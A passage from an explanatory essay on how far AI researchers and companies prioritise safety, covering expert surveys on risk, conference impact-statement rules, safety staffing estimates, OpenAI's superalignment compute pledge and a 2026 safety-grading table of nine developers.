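Respondents in the same round gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. But more of them worried about nearer problems. Portfolio reports that 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when they could write in any answer. These results are compatible, since people can take a remote disaster seriously even if it isn't the first worry that comes to mind. But they suggest that many respondents have in mind a different kind of safety research from the kind counted in the forum post, which has no category for false information.

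AI Impacts sent its latest invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, before it removed people it had invited by mistake. Grace argues in *FAQ* that critics have underestimated how robust the method is, partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was terse. Still, researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about its future, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which have been publishing less. The wording also matters a great deal. The date by which the survey forecast a 50% chance of full automation was 2042 when AI Impacts asked about every task, but 2098 when it asked about every occupation.

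Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the 2017 Asilomar conference, led a panel on the future of AI research as president of the AAAI. The panel's 24 researchers covered 17 topics, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities. When asked to choose between purposes, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI.

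The large majority who seemed to favour a new purpose were given a lopsided choice. Hardly anyone favours unacceptable risks, so it is more surprising that nearly a quarter chose AGI. Those in the majority also gave up less than it seems, because 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers predate the models of 2026, which might have changed some minds. In the same report, published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025), 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. Most respondents thought that risk should constrain how AI systems are built, but did not see it as a reason to stop the research.

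Opinion may have shifted again since the AI Impacts round of December 2024, when only a third of respondents preferred a slower pace. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about the most powerful models. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of these models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred the current pace. The new sample is small, the questions differ, and the researchers answered after weeks of alarming news, so this is at most a hint that more of them would make a real sacrifice for safety.

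### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences can change researchers' habits more directly than declarations can, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers who submitted theoretical papers could write that this did not apply. The next year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, in which authors answer many questions on matters such as reproducing the experiments, including whether they have discussed possible harms to society. A paper can still be accepted if the answer is no. NeurIPS also sends papers that worry its reviewers to ethics reviewers, and in April 2023 it announced a code of ethics.

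The ready-made statement of purpose at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, is still about progress in the field. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but it supplies a standard text for authors who have nothing to highlight. Those who use it declare that the goal of their work is to advance machine learning and that none of its many possible consequences needs particular mention.

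These rules make researchers consider harm at least briefly, whereas the papers from 2008 to 2019 mostly contain no such discussion. However, researchers write the statement after finishing the research, too late for it to affect their choice of project, and it covers only their own paper. *Making Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the values behind IQ tests and machine-learning benchmarks, endorses the point that ethical risks arising from the structure of the whole field are important and hard to tackle. For example, many papers may together make surveillance cheaper even though each one looks harmless.

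At least one prominent researcher gave up promising work because of its effects. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images. In February 2020, during an online discussion of the new NeurIPS rule, he said that he had stopped working on computer vision because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. Researchers would act this way if benefit had replaced capability as their goal. But two months later other people released a fourth version of YOLO, and work on it has continued.

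### Staff, computing power and grades

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the field spends on safety compared with capability, because companies do not publish a breakdown and many engineers work on both. In a 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. AI Impacts found email addresses for nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading outlets in 2023. The 600 technical safety researchers equal about 3% of that number, but the comparison is rough because some safety researchers never publish at those outlets and McAleese could count only people he could identify.

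In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Outsiders could check this promise, at least roughly. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The team's members said they had trouble getting even much smaller amounts. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned.

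The Future of Life Institute now grades companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, like a US grade point average.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Sharing information | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
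| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The existential safety grade measures how well a company has prepared for AI systems that could threaten humanity. None of the nine companies got above a D+, and all of them got a better grade for sharing information. Among the companies with earlier grades, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had lower existential safety grades than the previous winter, and only Meta had a higher one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

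The institute that published the grades campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which gives it a reason to want low grades for the companies trying to build it. Reviewers with other priorities might give more weight to current harms, where Anthropic got a B- and the two next-best companies got a C. But the ranking is harder to attribute to the institute's politics than the low grades are, because all nine companies were graded on the same indicators and the gap between the first and the last is more than two full grades.
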